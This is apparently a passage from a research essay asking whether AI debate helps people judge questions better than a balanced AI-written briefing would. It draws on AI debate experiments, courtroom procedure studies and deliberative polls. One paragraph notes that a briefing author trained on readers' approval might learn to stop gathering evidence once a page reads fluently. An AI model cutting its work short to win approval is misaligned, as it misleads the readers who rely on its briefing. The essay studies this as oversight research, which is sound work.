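The arguments made people defer less to the chatbot. Going by the average shifts in the two groups, someone who started out undecided would have ended up 83% sure of the chatbot's answer without the arguments and 74% sure with them. This seems to have helped on the questions the chatbot got wrong, where people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers saw no matching loss on the other questions. If the whole four-point difference in overall accuracy came from the quarter of questions the chatbot got wrong, the gain on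 those would be about 16 points.

But the researchers had not planned that analysis, and a test they had planned gave a less favourable result. They expected the arguments to help people tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, and so to lower trust mostly in the bad ones. They found no sign of this. The arguments may instead have made people more sceptical of everything the chatbot said.

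General scepticism makes people's judgments less accurate when the adviser is usually right. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probabilities people state and the truth, so lower is better. People scored 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. The researchers' explanation is that people who hadn't read the arguments trusted the chatbot more, and that this trust was mostly justified. With a less reliable chatbot, the arguments might have improved the score.

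A second experiment in *Confirmation bias* suggests that telling readers what to check may not improve a briefing. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with an AI's answer and about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of the freelancers also got an AI-written list of points to look into. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it.

An older experiment gives a better idea of when a second case is worth having. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to decide whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool others. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also got one kind of help: ten Wikipedia passages, one ChatGPT explanation that gave a verdict,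 two ChatGPT explanations that argued for opposite verdicts, or the passages together with the single explanation.

ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Si and colleagues reported people's accuracy separately for those claims and for the 22% on which it was wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
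|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| A case for each answer | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Showing both cases instead of the single explanation cost 14 points when the explanation was right and gained 21 points when it was wrong. Which one is better overall depends on how often the explanation is wrong. If that share is *w*, the two come out equal when

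0.14 × (1 − *w*) = 0.21 × *w*

which gives *w* = 0.14 ÷ 0.35 = 0.40. Two-sided text pays only if the single explanation is wrong more than 40% of the time. At the actual rate of 22%, the table implies that people would be right about 76% of the time with one explanation and 69% with two opposed ones.

The 40% figure is rough. Each group had only 16 people, and their scores varied enough that the true break-even point could be anywhere from about 15% to 65%. The calculation also assumes that people would keep trusting the explanations however often they were wrong, but anyone who noticed ChatGPT getting two claims in five wrong would probably trust it less. The version of ChatGPT was from 2023, and if today's models get fewer such claims wrong, a second case is even less likely to do more good than harm on questions of this kind.

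The passages are a more relevant comparison because, like a balanced briefing, they supply material without a verdict. People shown the two opposed cases scored 6 points lower than people shown the passages when the single explanation was right, and 2 points higher when it was wrong. The single explanation would therefore have to be wrong more than 75% of the time for the opposed cases to do better overall, and the 2-point gain was not statistically significant. However, people needed about two and a half minutes per claim to read the passages, compared with one minute for the single explanation.

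The false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins shows why the two cases were hard to use. ChatGPT ranked him third in its case for the claim and fifth in its case against, and a reader who didn't follow baseball had no way to choose between them. Another round of argument might only have repeated the dispute, but a single line from the source would have settled it.

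When people gave reasons for their decisions, they most often said that one case was more convincing than the other (42%). In another 27% of decisions, both cases pointed to the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong one. Part of the benefit of two-sided text therefore came from this failure, and a model better at arguing for wrong answers might not reveal the right one in this way.

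When Si and colleagues showed people both the passages and the single explanation, accuracy on the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong was 43%. This was lower than with the passages alone, though the groups were too small to be sure of the difference. Some people apparently still followed the explanation's verdict with the evidence beside it, which is a good reason for a briefing to leave out a recommendation. Readers of such a briefing might be as accurate as those who read the passages and nearly as fast as those who read the explanation, but the experiment didn't test this.

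### Judges who already had a view

Rahman and colleagues let the two sides reply to each other, which neither of these experiments did, and recruited people with strong opinions. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In each session, a judge gave an initial verdict, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then gave a final verdict. The judge could question the advisers, who all had sources to cite.

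The ten-point gap in final accuracy is slightly larger than debate's effect, because judges in the debate sessions started a little ahead. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in the consultancy sessions fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the gap came from judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptical judges improved with both procedures, and the difference between their final scores (69.0% and 64.3%) was not statistically significant.

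The average for consultancy combines two very different results. Combining the figures that Rahman and colleagues give for each type of session shows that judges' accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from about 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. Accuracy after debate was 70%, between the two. An adviser who told the truth in 70% of sessions would have matched debate, and a more truthful one would have beaten it. The break-even error rate of 30% is not far from the 40% in the fact-checking experiment, although the people, models and claims were all different. Both estimates have the same weakness, because judges might trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually honest.

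The single adviser's error rate also helps explain why calibration improved here but worsened in *Confirmation bias*. The Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultants here argued for the wrong answer half the time, so judges who trusted them were often confidently wrong. The chatbot in the other experiment was wrong only a quarter of the time, so people who trusted it were usually right.

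Rahman and colleagues also had two AI models identify the persuasive techniques in the transcripts. Both models detected conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates, but in only 43% to 56% of consultancies, depending on the judge's views and whether the consultant argued for the truth. Seeing conflicting evidence may account for much of what the judges gained from debate, and an honest author with the same sources could include such evidence in a briefing.

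In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people were likely to have weak opinions, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic passenger aircraft. They used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, for the debaters and the consultant. The two debaters each had three turns of up to 100 words. Unlike the COVID-19 judges, each participant judged only one session, so there was no carry-over between debates.

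The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate was measured in only some of the project's 507 people, who were spread across five conditions. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in the consultancy condition. About 38 of the 92 chose the right answer before the debate and 53 afterwards.

The debate group also started low, at 41%. There were two possible answers, so random guessing would be expected to raise its score to 50%. Its final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing for a group of this size. The consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the two groups ended about 9 points apart, a gap that could also be due to chance. The debate group's 16-point improvement was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of how debate compares with other ways of informing people than its size suggests.

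In Carro and colleagues' project, AI judges gained from debate much less consistently than people did. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. The AI models probably knew most of the facts already, while the people did not. If this is right, much of what people gained from debate was information they could also get from a briefing.

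A variation on the experiment is consistent with this. Some people read a debate on one aspect of a subject and then answered a question about a different aspect. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, for example, they might answer a question about an aircraft accident in 2000. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the question the debaters had argued about. Readers may have picked up general background, such as the existence of supersonic airliners, and not just a sense of who had won. But the 58.4% score was too uncertain to distinguish from guessing.

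Carro and colleagues had some judges discuss the debate in small groups afterwards, which barely changed their accuracy, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. Combining several people's separate verdicts, with more weight given to confident ones, produced the best result, at 65.3%. An experimenter could do the same with verdicts from people who had read a briefing, so this advantage is not specific to debate.

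### What a third group would have shown

In both experiments, debate showed judges a second side and also had the two sides argue against each other, and either could have caused the improvement. A third group that read a balanced briefing would have helped to separate the two effects.

In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o could have written the briefing from the same sources that the debaters cited. If people who read it had also finished near 70%, a fair account of the evidence would have been enough. If they had stayed near 60%, the debate format would probably explain the difference, unless the briefing was poor. Results from the mainstream judges would have been especially informative, because when they began with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, they kept it only 40% of the time. A briefing isn't written to persuade people of a wrong answer, so it should have prevented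 most of that loss.

A third group would also have helped Carro and colleagues by showing how much accuracy rises when people read 600 words on an unfamiliar subject and think again. The question about a different aspect would be useful too. If briefing readers did better on it and debate readers did better on the question the debaters had argued about, this would suggest that people learn more about a subject from a briefing, while a debate helps them settle a particular dispute. A briefing might then be more useful to someone deciding a broad question such as bus fares.

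Even then, the results would concern questions of fact. Carro and colleagues considered using contested value questions but decided against it, and plan to study them separately. They reasoned that a change in someone's beliefs would not show that their judgment had improved, and that value questions would need different measures, such as bias or fairness. So the strongest evidence that debate helps people with prior beliefs comes from questions where one side is wrong and a debater can win by exposing the error.

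*Consensus or Diversity?*, another recent paper, studies AI facilitators in group discussions among Dutch participants about two polarising climate policies. One facilitator adds perspectives, and the other summarises what people have said and looks for common ground. The second is somewhat like a briefing, but the first differs from a debate because it doesn't have two advocates competing for a verdict.

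Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, compared a single AI author with AI debate. They asked the economists behind 44 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier studies, to rank three AI reports on their own paper by how useful each was for improving it, without knowing which system had written which. One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and the other two came from debate systems that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. Havranek and Irsova concluded that debate probably did not help. The economists read only the finished reports, not the arguments behind them, so the study tested whether debate improves AI writing, not whether reading a debate helps people decide. Still, it suggests that having AI systems argue before writing a briefing may not make the briefing any better.

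## Two advocates or one neutral investigator: evidence from courts and committees

The AI experiments that showed people both sides did not include a fair account from one neutral source. Legal researchers began testing something close to this in the early 1970s, because court systems differ in a similar way. In an adversarial procedure, used in Britain and the United States, each party gathers and presents evidence for its own side. In an inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, a neutral official gathers and presents the evidence.

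Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, compares criminal trials in which the judge leads the questioning with those in which opposing lawyers do. The continental judge starts with a file that summarises what each witness knows, lets the witness tell the story, and then asks most of the questions. In an Anglo-American court, lawyers call and prepare their own witnesses, the opposing lawyer cross-examines them, and the judge or jury mostly listens. Damaska warns that a judge who has read the file forms an early theory and may then be more receptive to evidence that fits it. Damaska also warns that a lawyer preparing a witness can fill gaps in the witness's memory without meaning to, and that a fact that suits neither side may never come out in court.

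### The same fifty facts from one voice or two

In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether adversarial presentation makes decision-makers less influenced by what they already expect. As Damaska describes the experiment, college students judged whether a man who used force against an attacker in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard 50 short statements of fact, half pointing towards guilt and half towards innocence. In one arm, a single person read out all 50, keeping the two groups of facts separate. In the other, a "prosecution" and a "defense" read out 25 each.

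The researchers also led half the students to expect a guilty verdict. They did this by reading out a series of cases in which similar behaviour had mostly been unlawful, according to Diamond and Zeisel's review of Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book on the project.

Among students without this preparation, the number of presenters made no significant difference. Students who expected guilt were more likely to convict after hearing one presenter than after hearing two. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the incriminating facts. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people expect an advocate to be partial and discount what the advocate says, but are less wary of someone who seems balanced. If so, a reader who already dislikes free buses might take the "no" half of a neutral briefing more seriously than the same words from an opponent of free buses.

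Both arms used the same facts, so the design comes close to comparing advocates with a content-matched briefing, a neutral rewrite that keeps a debate's arguments but drops its adversarial format. But the two presenters never replied to each other, so the adversarial arm was closer to double consultancy than to debate.

Damaska objected that the experiment had no right answer, because the evidence was evenly balanced by design. The students who resisted their expectation may have been the ones who got it wrong. He also pointed out that the decision-makers listened passively in both arms, whereas an inquisitorial judge asks questions. Diamond and Zeisel similarly objected that the laboratory versions of the two legal systems differed more than the real ones do. Damaska's objection about passive judges matters less here, because someone reading a briefing is passive too.

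The method doesn't check verdicts against a right answer, which is a limitation but also makes it usable on questions of value. For example, an experimenter could lead two randomly chosen groups to expect different conclusions about free buses, then give both the same material. The smaller the difference between their verdicts, the less their expectations affected them. A small difference wouldn't show that either group had chosen well, and a text that pushed everyone hard towards one answer would also produce one.

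### Who looks harder for evidence

Lawyers often defend the adversarial system by saying that advocates find more facts. Lind, Thibaut and Walker tested this claim with 104 first-year law students in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973). Each acted as a lawyer in a case about a man who had stabbed a friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down.

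The students bought facts about the case with points they believed were worth money, and each new fact cost more than the last. Half were advocates, who stood to earn more if their client won. The researchers told the other half to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". They also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found helped the client.

Advocates searched harder than neutral lawyers only when the facts were against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, advocates bought an average of 26 facts, compared with about 20 for neutral lawyers. With 50% or 75% in their favour, there was no significant difference. The judge did not end up with more information from advocates. Pairs of lawyers passed on between 18 and 20 different facts on average, whether both were advocates, both were neutral or there was one of each.

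The mix of facts changed because advocates passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral lawyers passed on roughly what they had found.

| Who presented the evidence | Share favouring a side when 50% of the facts found did | Share favouring a side when 25% of the facts found did |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | About 50% | About 25% |
| Two advocates | About 50% | About 36% |
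| An advocate for that side and a neutral lawyer | About 60% | About 33% |

Two advocates gave an accurate picture of balanced evidence but made a weak case look stronger than it was. A rough calculation shows why. When facing another advocate, advocates with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of which would have helped them. Advocates with the stronger case bought only 17, about 13 of which would have helped them. If each side presents only its helpful facts, the weaker side supplies 7 out of 20, or 35%. If both had bought 20 facts, they would have presented 5 and 15, matching the original 25–75 split. The researchers attributed the distortion to the weaker side searching more, since advocates with the stronger case stopped at about the same point as neutral lawyers.

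Lind and colleagues saw the losing side's harder search as partly a virtue, because the first facts found may be unrepresentative and the extra searching helps to correct for that. If the first facts are representative, however, the judge gets too favourable a view of the weaker case.

Diamond and Zeisel doubted that practising lawyers would behave like the students, who had only one case to win. An overworked public defender might neglect a weak case and spend the time on a stronger one.

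### A fact that one side wants hidden

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, studied disputes in which one party knew a fact that damaged its own case. The inquisitorial procedure was better at revealing that fact when the opponent had no idea there was anything to find, but the adversarial procedure was better when the opponent had some clue, presumably because the opponent then knew what to ask about.

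When a party could easily produce helpful evidence but doesn't, a judge can infer that it has probably found none. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* models this reasoning mathematically. In the model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better than the inquisitorial one, even if an investigating judge would be, on average, as well informed as the two parties.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that people did not draw these inferences. When the decisive facts stayed hidden, people judging under the adversarial procedure were more inclined to split the money equally. On the bus question, this would be like halving the fare because two sides had argued about it, regardless of the evidence.

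Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, studied outright lying. They gave people two-choice mathematics problems from a school test, paying 50 cents for each right answer and deducting 50 cents for each wrong one. Two other participants, acting as experts, saw the solution and then announced an answer. One expert gained when people chose correctly and the other when they chose wrongly, but nobody else knew which was which.

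People who heard from two experts did better than a control group working alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. They did better mainly because both experts sometimes told the truth, and people sensibly trusted an answer that the two agreed on. A penalty for lying often made the experts more truthful, and small penalties could work as well as large ones.

When the experts could exchange reasons, people did better still, even though the two experts then always announced different answers. This somewhat supports letting debaters argue with each other. But without the exchange, the experts said only "a" or "b" and gave no reasons, so the improvement may have come from hearing reasons rather than from refutation. Boudreau and McCubbins also compared people who heard competing experts with people who got no help, not with people who heard one honest expert, who would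 presumably have helped most.

### When rivals will reveal everything

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out conditions under which competition between the parties gives a judge all the relevant information, even if the judge naively believes whatever they present. Suppose a city is choosing a bus fare and would choose $1 if it knew all the facts. One advocate wants the lowest possible fare and the other wants the highest. Both know all the facts and can withhold evidence but not fake it.

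If the city has seen only part of the evidence and is leaning towards $2, the low-fare advocate would rather have $1 and can get it by producing the rest. If the city is leaning towards free travel, the high-fare advocate has the same reason to speak up. $1 is the only fare at which neither advocate gains by revealing more. The city doesn't have to work out who is hiding what, because one of the advocates will want to correct any mistake it is about to make.

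This argument holds even when there is no single correct answer. If this city were fully informed, its priorities would lead it to choose the $1 fare, but a city with other priorities might choose $2. On questions of value, then, the theory predicts that judges will make informed decisions, but not that they will agree.

The result depends on each of its conditions. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* notes that in later models, adversarial procedures help to reveal information in many settings but not all. One important condition is that presenting evidence costs nothing. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) showed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when presenting evidence is costly, each party may reveal less because another might speak, and the judge can be worse off with two informants than with one. An AI debater with a strict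 word limit faces such a cost, since each fact it mentions takes the place of another.

Refutation doesn't always help in these models either. In Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, each party can use a challenge to try to persuade the court that the other has withheld something. Without suitable safeguards, these challenges make the court's decisions worse.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares how the two procedures summarise evidence. In its model, the parties are better informed than an official. Under the adversarial procedure, however, each party produces only its most favourable evidence, and the court works from the difference between the two. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the official reports the average.

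Suppose five cities tried free buses and ridership rose by 5%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 70%. A neutral official would report an average of about 22%. Two advocates would cite 5% and 70%, and a judge who split the difference would get 37.5%. If the evidence were spread more evenly around the middle, the two methods would nearly agree, and the advocates' better information could make theirs the better method. Kobayashi and Froeb concluded that neither procedure is always better.

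*Adversarial Decision Making*, by Froeb and Ganglmair, reaches a conclusion similar to the law students' results. When a court can't reliably tell which side's account fits the evidence better, its decisions lean towards the less likely and more extreme account. This bias shrinks as evidence accumulates. Many policy questions have been tested in only a few relevant trials, so the bias could easily be large for a judge reading a debate about free buses.

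### Paying someone to look both ways

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already have the evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole asked how to get someone to look for it, and argued that two advocates can be cheaper to motivate than one investigator.

Suppose the city can make its buses free, raise the fare or leave it alone. If strong evidence turns up for only one of the two changes, the city makes that change. If strong evidence turns up for neither or both, it leaves the fare alone. Looking for evidence for one of the changes takes $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. The city can't see how hard anyone has looked, so it can only offer a bonus based on its final decision.

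A bonus for leaving the fare alone would reward an investigator for doing nothing, so the city offers one only if the fare changes. An investigator who searches in one direction has a 30% chance of getting it. One who searches in both directions gets it if exactly one search succeeds, which has a probability of

2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

The second search adds only 12 percentage points to the chance of earning the bonus, because it sometimes turns up evidence that cancels out what the first search found. To justify $1,000 of effort, the bonus must be at least $1,000 ÷ 0.12, or about $8,333. At that bonus, the city pays $3,500 on average for $2,000 worth of work.

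Now suppose the city hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only if the city makes the change that advocate argued for. An advocate gets the bonus if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 21% of the time. A bonus of $1,000 ÷ 0.21, or about $4,762, is enough to make searching worthwhile. The city pays each advocate $1,000 on average, for a total of $2,000.

If searches succeeded half the time or more, the second search would not improve the investigator's chances of earning the bonus, so no bonus of this kind would get both searches done. The bonus also rewards cheating, because an investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides gets $8,333 for hiding one side's evidence and nothing for reporting it all.

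The argument depends heavily on the city paying according to the final decision. If the city could recognise solid evidence and paid about $3,333 for each piece, whichever side it supported, one investigator would search for evidence on both sides for an average of $2,000, and the advocates would have no advantage.

An AI author doesn't need to be paid. A developer can tell it to search for evidence on both sides and check its search record to see whether it did. The computing bill is about the same as for two debaters who search one side each. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) found that a given level of justice always costs society less under the adversarial procedure, but that the parties' wealth limits how much they investigate. That drawback also disappears if a developer gives both debaters the same budget.

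Training brings back part of the problem, because rewards shape an AI system's behaviour much as a bonus shapes an investigator's. A briefing author trained on readers' approval might learn to stop looking for evidence once it has enough for a fluent page. Arnesen and colleagues saw something similar when debaters learned to quote more evidence and consultants did not. The remedy in the city's case was to pay for evidence, and a developer could likewise reward the briefing author for each sound point it finds on either side. This is harder on questions of value, where people may disagree about which points are sound.

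### Devil's advocates in business

Companies face a similar choice. A manager with a big decision often gets a single expert report that recommends a plan. Management researchers have compared relying on that report alone with two ways of challenging it. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises the plan without offering another. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the manager hears the two plans debated.

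Suppose an expert recommends free buses on the assumption that the state will replace the lost fares. A devil's advocate would point out that the state has promised nothing. Someone using dialectical inquiry would assume the state won't pay and argue for keeping the fare and running more buses.

In a meta-analysis of the laboratory experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Schwenk (1990) found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert report alone. Dialectical inquiry had no reliable advantage over the report, even though it is closer to a full debate than devil's advocacy is. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that AI judges got nearly all of debate's benefit from a critic's first message.

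The expert report was easy to improve on, however, because it recommended one course of action, which makes it more like open consultancy than a balanced briefing. A good briefing would already include the fact that the state has promised nothing, leaving a devil's advocate with less to add. Schwenk's result is a reason to also test a briefing followed by a short criticism from a second author. If judges do as well with that as with a full debate, there is little reason to run the debate.

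### What carries over to AI debaters

Human parties to a dispute often know things an official doesn't, such as how long a tenant's heating has been off. In Kobayashi and Froeb's model, this better information is the main advantage of the adversarial procedure. AI debaters rarely have it. They have usually read the same sources as a briefing's author would, and they are often copies of the same model. Block, Parker and their co-authors found the adversarial procedure better when each side can guess what the other is hiding, as AI debaters usually can. But if the model has no information about Kansas City's decision to end free buses, neither copy will mention it.

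AI debates also usually give each side equal space, whereas the law students could stop looking for evidence whenever they liked. If three-quarters of the good evidence is against free buses, but each side has enough to fill 500 words, the judge still reads 500 words for and 500 against. That could make a weak case look stronger than it did in Lind and colleagues' experiment, where the judge saw a 36–64 split. A briefing can give more space to the side with more evidence, but the judge then has to trust the writer to get the proportions right, which is risky if the writer is biased.

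The tendency to discount known advocates probably carries over to human judges, because it depends on what they believe about the source. An experimenter can test this by showing two groups the same text, telling one that a neutral AI system wrote it and the other that two AI advocates did. If the second group relies less on its prior expectations, some of debate's effect comes from the label.

Human advocates also tend to believe their own side. In the experiment *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored the same offenders' files. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that an adversarial role distorts how people in the legal system interpret evidence and what they believe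 about their case. A developer can reduce this problem by having a fresh copy of the model, with no record of arguing for either side, write the briefing.

People may prefer a debate even when it doesn't help them. Diamond and Zeisel report that students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial procedure, including those whose own courts don't use it. In another experiment they reviewed, people watching a dispute were more satisfied with two lawyers than with one, and whose side the lawyers were on made no further difference. Judges who say that a debate was fairer than a briefing may be expressing the same preference.

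## Information-only groups in deliberation experiments

Deliberation researchers, who bring members of the public together to discuss policy, have long asked whether opinions change because people talk or because they read the briefing beforehand. To find out, some add an information-only group, whose members get the written material but don't join the discussion. These groups are the closest thing in the research to a balanced-briefing arm, but most of them considered policy questions with no established correct answer.

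### What happens in a deliberative poll

A deliberative poll tries to find out what people would think about an issue if they had learned about it and discussed it. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes a large one held in Dallas in 2019. The researchers first surveyed 523 registered voters from across the United States on 47 policy proposals. The participants then received briefing materials with arguments for and against each option, which a committee of people with differing views had checked for balance and accuracy. Over a long weekend, they discussed the issues in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts with different views. Before leaving, they answered the same survey again.

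Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals, and by the end of the weekend their average positions had moved closer on 20 of them. The views of a control group of 844 people, who only answered the surveys, hardly changed. Ten months later, the participants' views had largely drifted back.

A before-and-after change like this can't show which part of the process caused it. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) point out in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* that participants get an invitation, a briefing, weeks to talk with friends and family, the formal sessions, and conversations over dinner. Answering a poll twice can also affect opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that when people answered the same questions again without deliberating, their opinions generally became less spread out.

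A control group that gets nothing lets researchers rule out the news and the repeated questions as causes of opinion change, but it doesn't separate the effects of everything else, including the information and the discussion. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, found that deliberators changed their views on immigration and climate change compared with a control group, but could not determine which of five possible mechanisms was responsible. With an information-only group, researchers can estimate what the discussion added by subtracting the readers' change from the deliberators' change, as long as the readers actually read the material.

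### Two issues in two orders

Farrar and colleagues built information-only groups into a single poll, held near New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002. The 133 participants considered two local issues: whether to expand the regional airport, and whether towns should share the property tax from new commercial development. Everyone received a briefing on both. On Saturday morning, half of the small groups discussed the airport and half discussed tax sharing. All participants then answered the survey at midday, and the groups swapped issues in the afternoon. At the midday survey, each half had formally discussed only one issue, so it served as the information-only group for the other issue.

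The researchers scored opinions on tax sharing from −1 to 1, with higher scores for people who preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to letting each town keep its own revenue. By midday, people who had discussed the issue had moved 0.313 towards sharing, while those who had only the briefing had barely moved (−0.012). When the briefing-only group later discussed the issue, they moved 0.318 towards sharing.

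On the airport, by contrast, people who had discussed it moved 0.168 towards ending the service and people who hadn't moved 0.085, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither half changed much afterwards. Farrar and colleagues think this was because the airport was already familiar. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year but had mentioned tax sharing only seven times. The published version of *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* adds that across seven deliberative polls, opinions moved less when people had known more at the start (a correlation of −0.61). Free buses are probably a familiar issue to many New Yorkers, as the airport was to these participants, so an experiment there might find no difference between debate and a briefing simply because neither changes many minds.

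The poll also suggests that discussion can help people see a choice in the same terms. Suppose a city can keep its bus fare, halve it or abolish it. A third of voters rank the options free, half, full. Another third rank them half, full, free, and the rest rank them full, free, half. Majorities then prefer free to half, half to full, and full to free, so no option beats both of the others. This can't happen if the options fit on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The last group doesn't fit this pattern because it ranks half fare, the middle option, last.

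Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. On tax sharing, this share rose from 52% to 80% over the whole poll. By midday, it had risen 21 points among people who had discussed the issue and 7 points among those who had not. People can agree on such a line and still disagree about where the city should be on it, so the measure does not require a correct answer.

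Another possible explanation for the briefing's poor results is that people barely read it. On two factual questions about tax sharing, the proportion of correct answers rose by 40 percentage points among people who had discussed the issue and by only 6 among those who had not. Two questions are a limited test, but the difference suggests that many participants hadn't read the briefing closely or had forgotten it.

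### Sending out the briefing alone

The organisers of a pilot citizens' assembly in Ireland in 2011 used an information-only group. *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) compared the 100 people who attended with 101 who received the experts' papers on one of the topics, how to close the government's budget deficit, and with a third group that received nothing.

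Support for water charges rose from 62% to almost 85% among those who attended, and opposition to a property tax fell from 58% to 40%. Neither changed significantly among the readers. Opposition to selling state assets rose from 49% to 91% among those who attended, while among readers it went from 53% to 49%.

These averages can hide changes that cancel out. If 20 readers turn against water charges and 20 others come to support them, average support stays the same. So O'Malley and colleagues also measured how far each person had moved in either direction. The people who attended had moved further than the readers on seven of eight questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, the sale of state assets and university fees. The two experts at the assembly had agreed on both, so the best evidence that the weekend had more effect than the papers comes from questions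 on which participants saw no disagreement between experts. Boudreau and McCubbins's participants behaved in much the same way, trusting an answer when both experts gave it.

The Irish groups also differed from the start. The readers had said they couldn't commit to the weekend, and they were less interested in politics than those who came. The researchers sent papers to 250 people, reinterviewed 101 of them, and had no check on whether anyone had read the papers.

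Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, avoided the first problem by assigning people to groups at random. They asked 503 Americans aged 50 or over whether they would want to take part in four kinds of medical study if they developed dementia. This is a question of values because people have to weigh the risk to themselves against the benefit to others. The researchers invited one group to a day of expert presentations and small-group discussion, mailed another the experts' annotated slides, and gave a third only the surveys.

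Willingness to take part, measured on a four-point scale, rose 0.21 to 0.30 points more in the discussion group than in the control group, and most of this difference lasted a month. The slides had no significant effect on willingness for any of the four studies. However, the researchers posted the slides together with the second survey, so some people may have answered before reading them. The third survey, a month later, avoided this problem and still showed no effect, but again nobody checked that people had read the slides. Sending materials this way is common. In the Community Forum, a larger American trial described in *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015), the reading-only group got its materials through an emailed link.

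*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) studied opinions in Tanzania about what to do with the country's newly discovered natural gas. Survey teams showed 702 randomly chosen people a balanced half-hour video on the options, and all of them watched it. The researchers invited 401 of them to a two-day event with small-group discussions and question sessions with experts, and 370 went.

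Weeks later, people who had seen only the video scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group on a knowledge test, but their views had not changed on any of five policy measures. People invited to the event scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on the test. Their support for exporting the gas had risen by 0.27 standard deviations, and their support for paying the revenue out to citizens in cash had fallen by 0.29.

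This is the strongest evidence here that a deliberative event can change opinions when a fair account of the issues does not. It is weaker evidence that discussion among participants caused the change, because the event lasted two days and the video half an hour, and participants could ask experts about whatever the video had left unclear. Sandefur and colleagues also found no sign that people moved towards the initial views of their small group or its facilitator. Those estimates are imprecise, but they make it more plausible that the experts' answers changed people's minds.

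A briefing may still have worked if opinions stay the same. Someone might learn what free buses cost, decide they are worth the money, and give the same answer as before with better reasons.

### Making sure that people read

In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of having a briefing from the effect of working through it. They recruited constituents of two US senators, Mike Crapo and Thom Tillis, to consider immigration reform, and told them the senators would receive a report on their answers. All participants had access to the same written information and short videos.

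In the public deliberation group, 198 people discussed the advantages and drawbacks of three approaches to reform in moderated online text chats, in groups of two to nine. Another 102 people deliberated individually on the same trade-offs, using a questionnaire that required them to watch the videos and spend a minimum amount of time before advancing. The last 102 people were in the information-only group and could skip the material.

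Afterwards everyone answered 41 questions, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1 and grouped into nine outcomes. The table shows the gains over the information-only group, in percentage points, for all the questions combined and for four of the outcomes.

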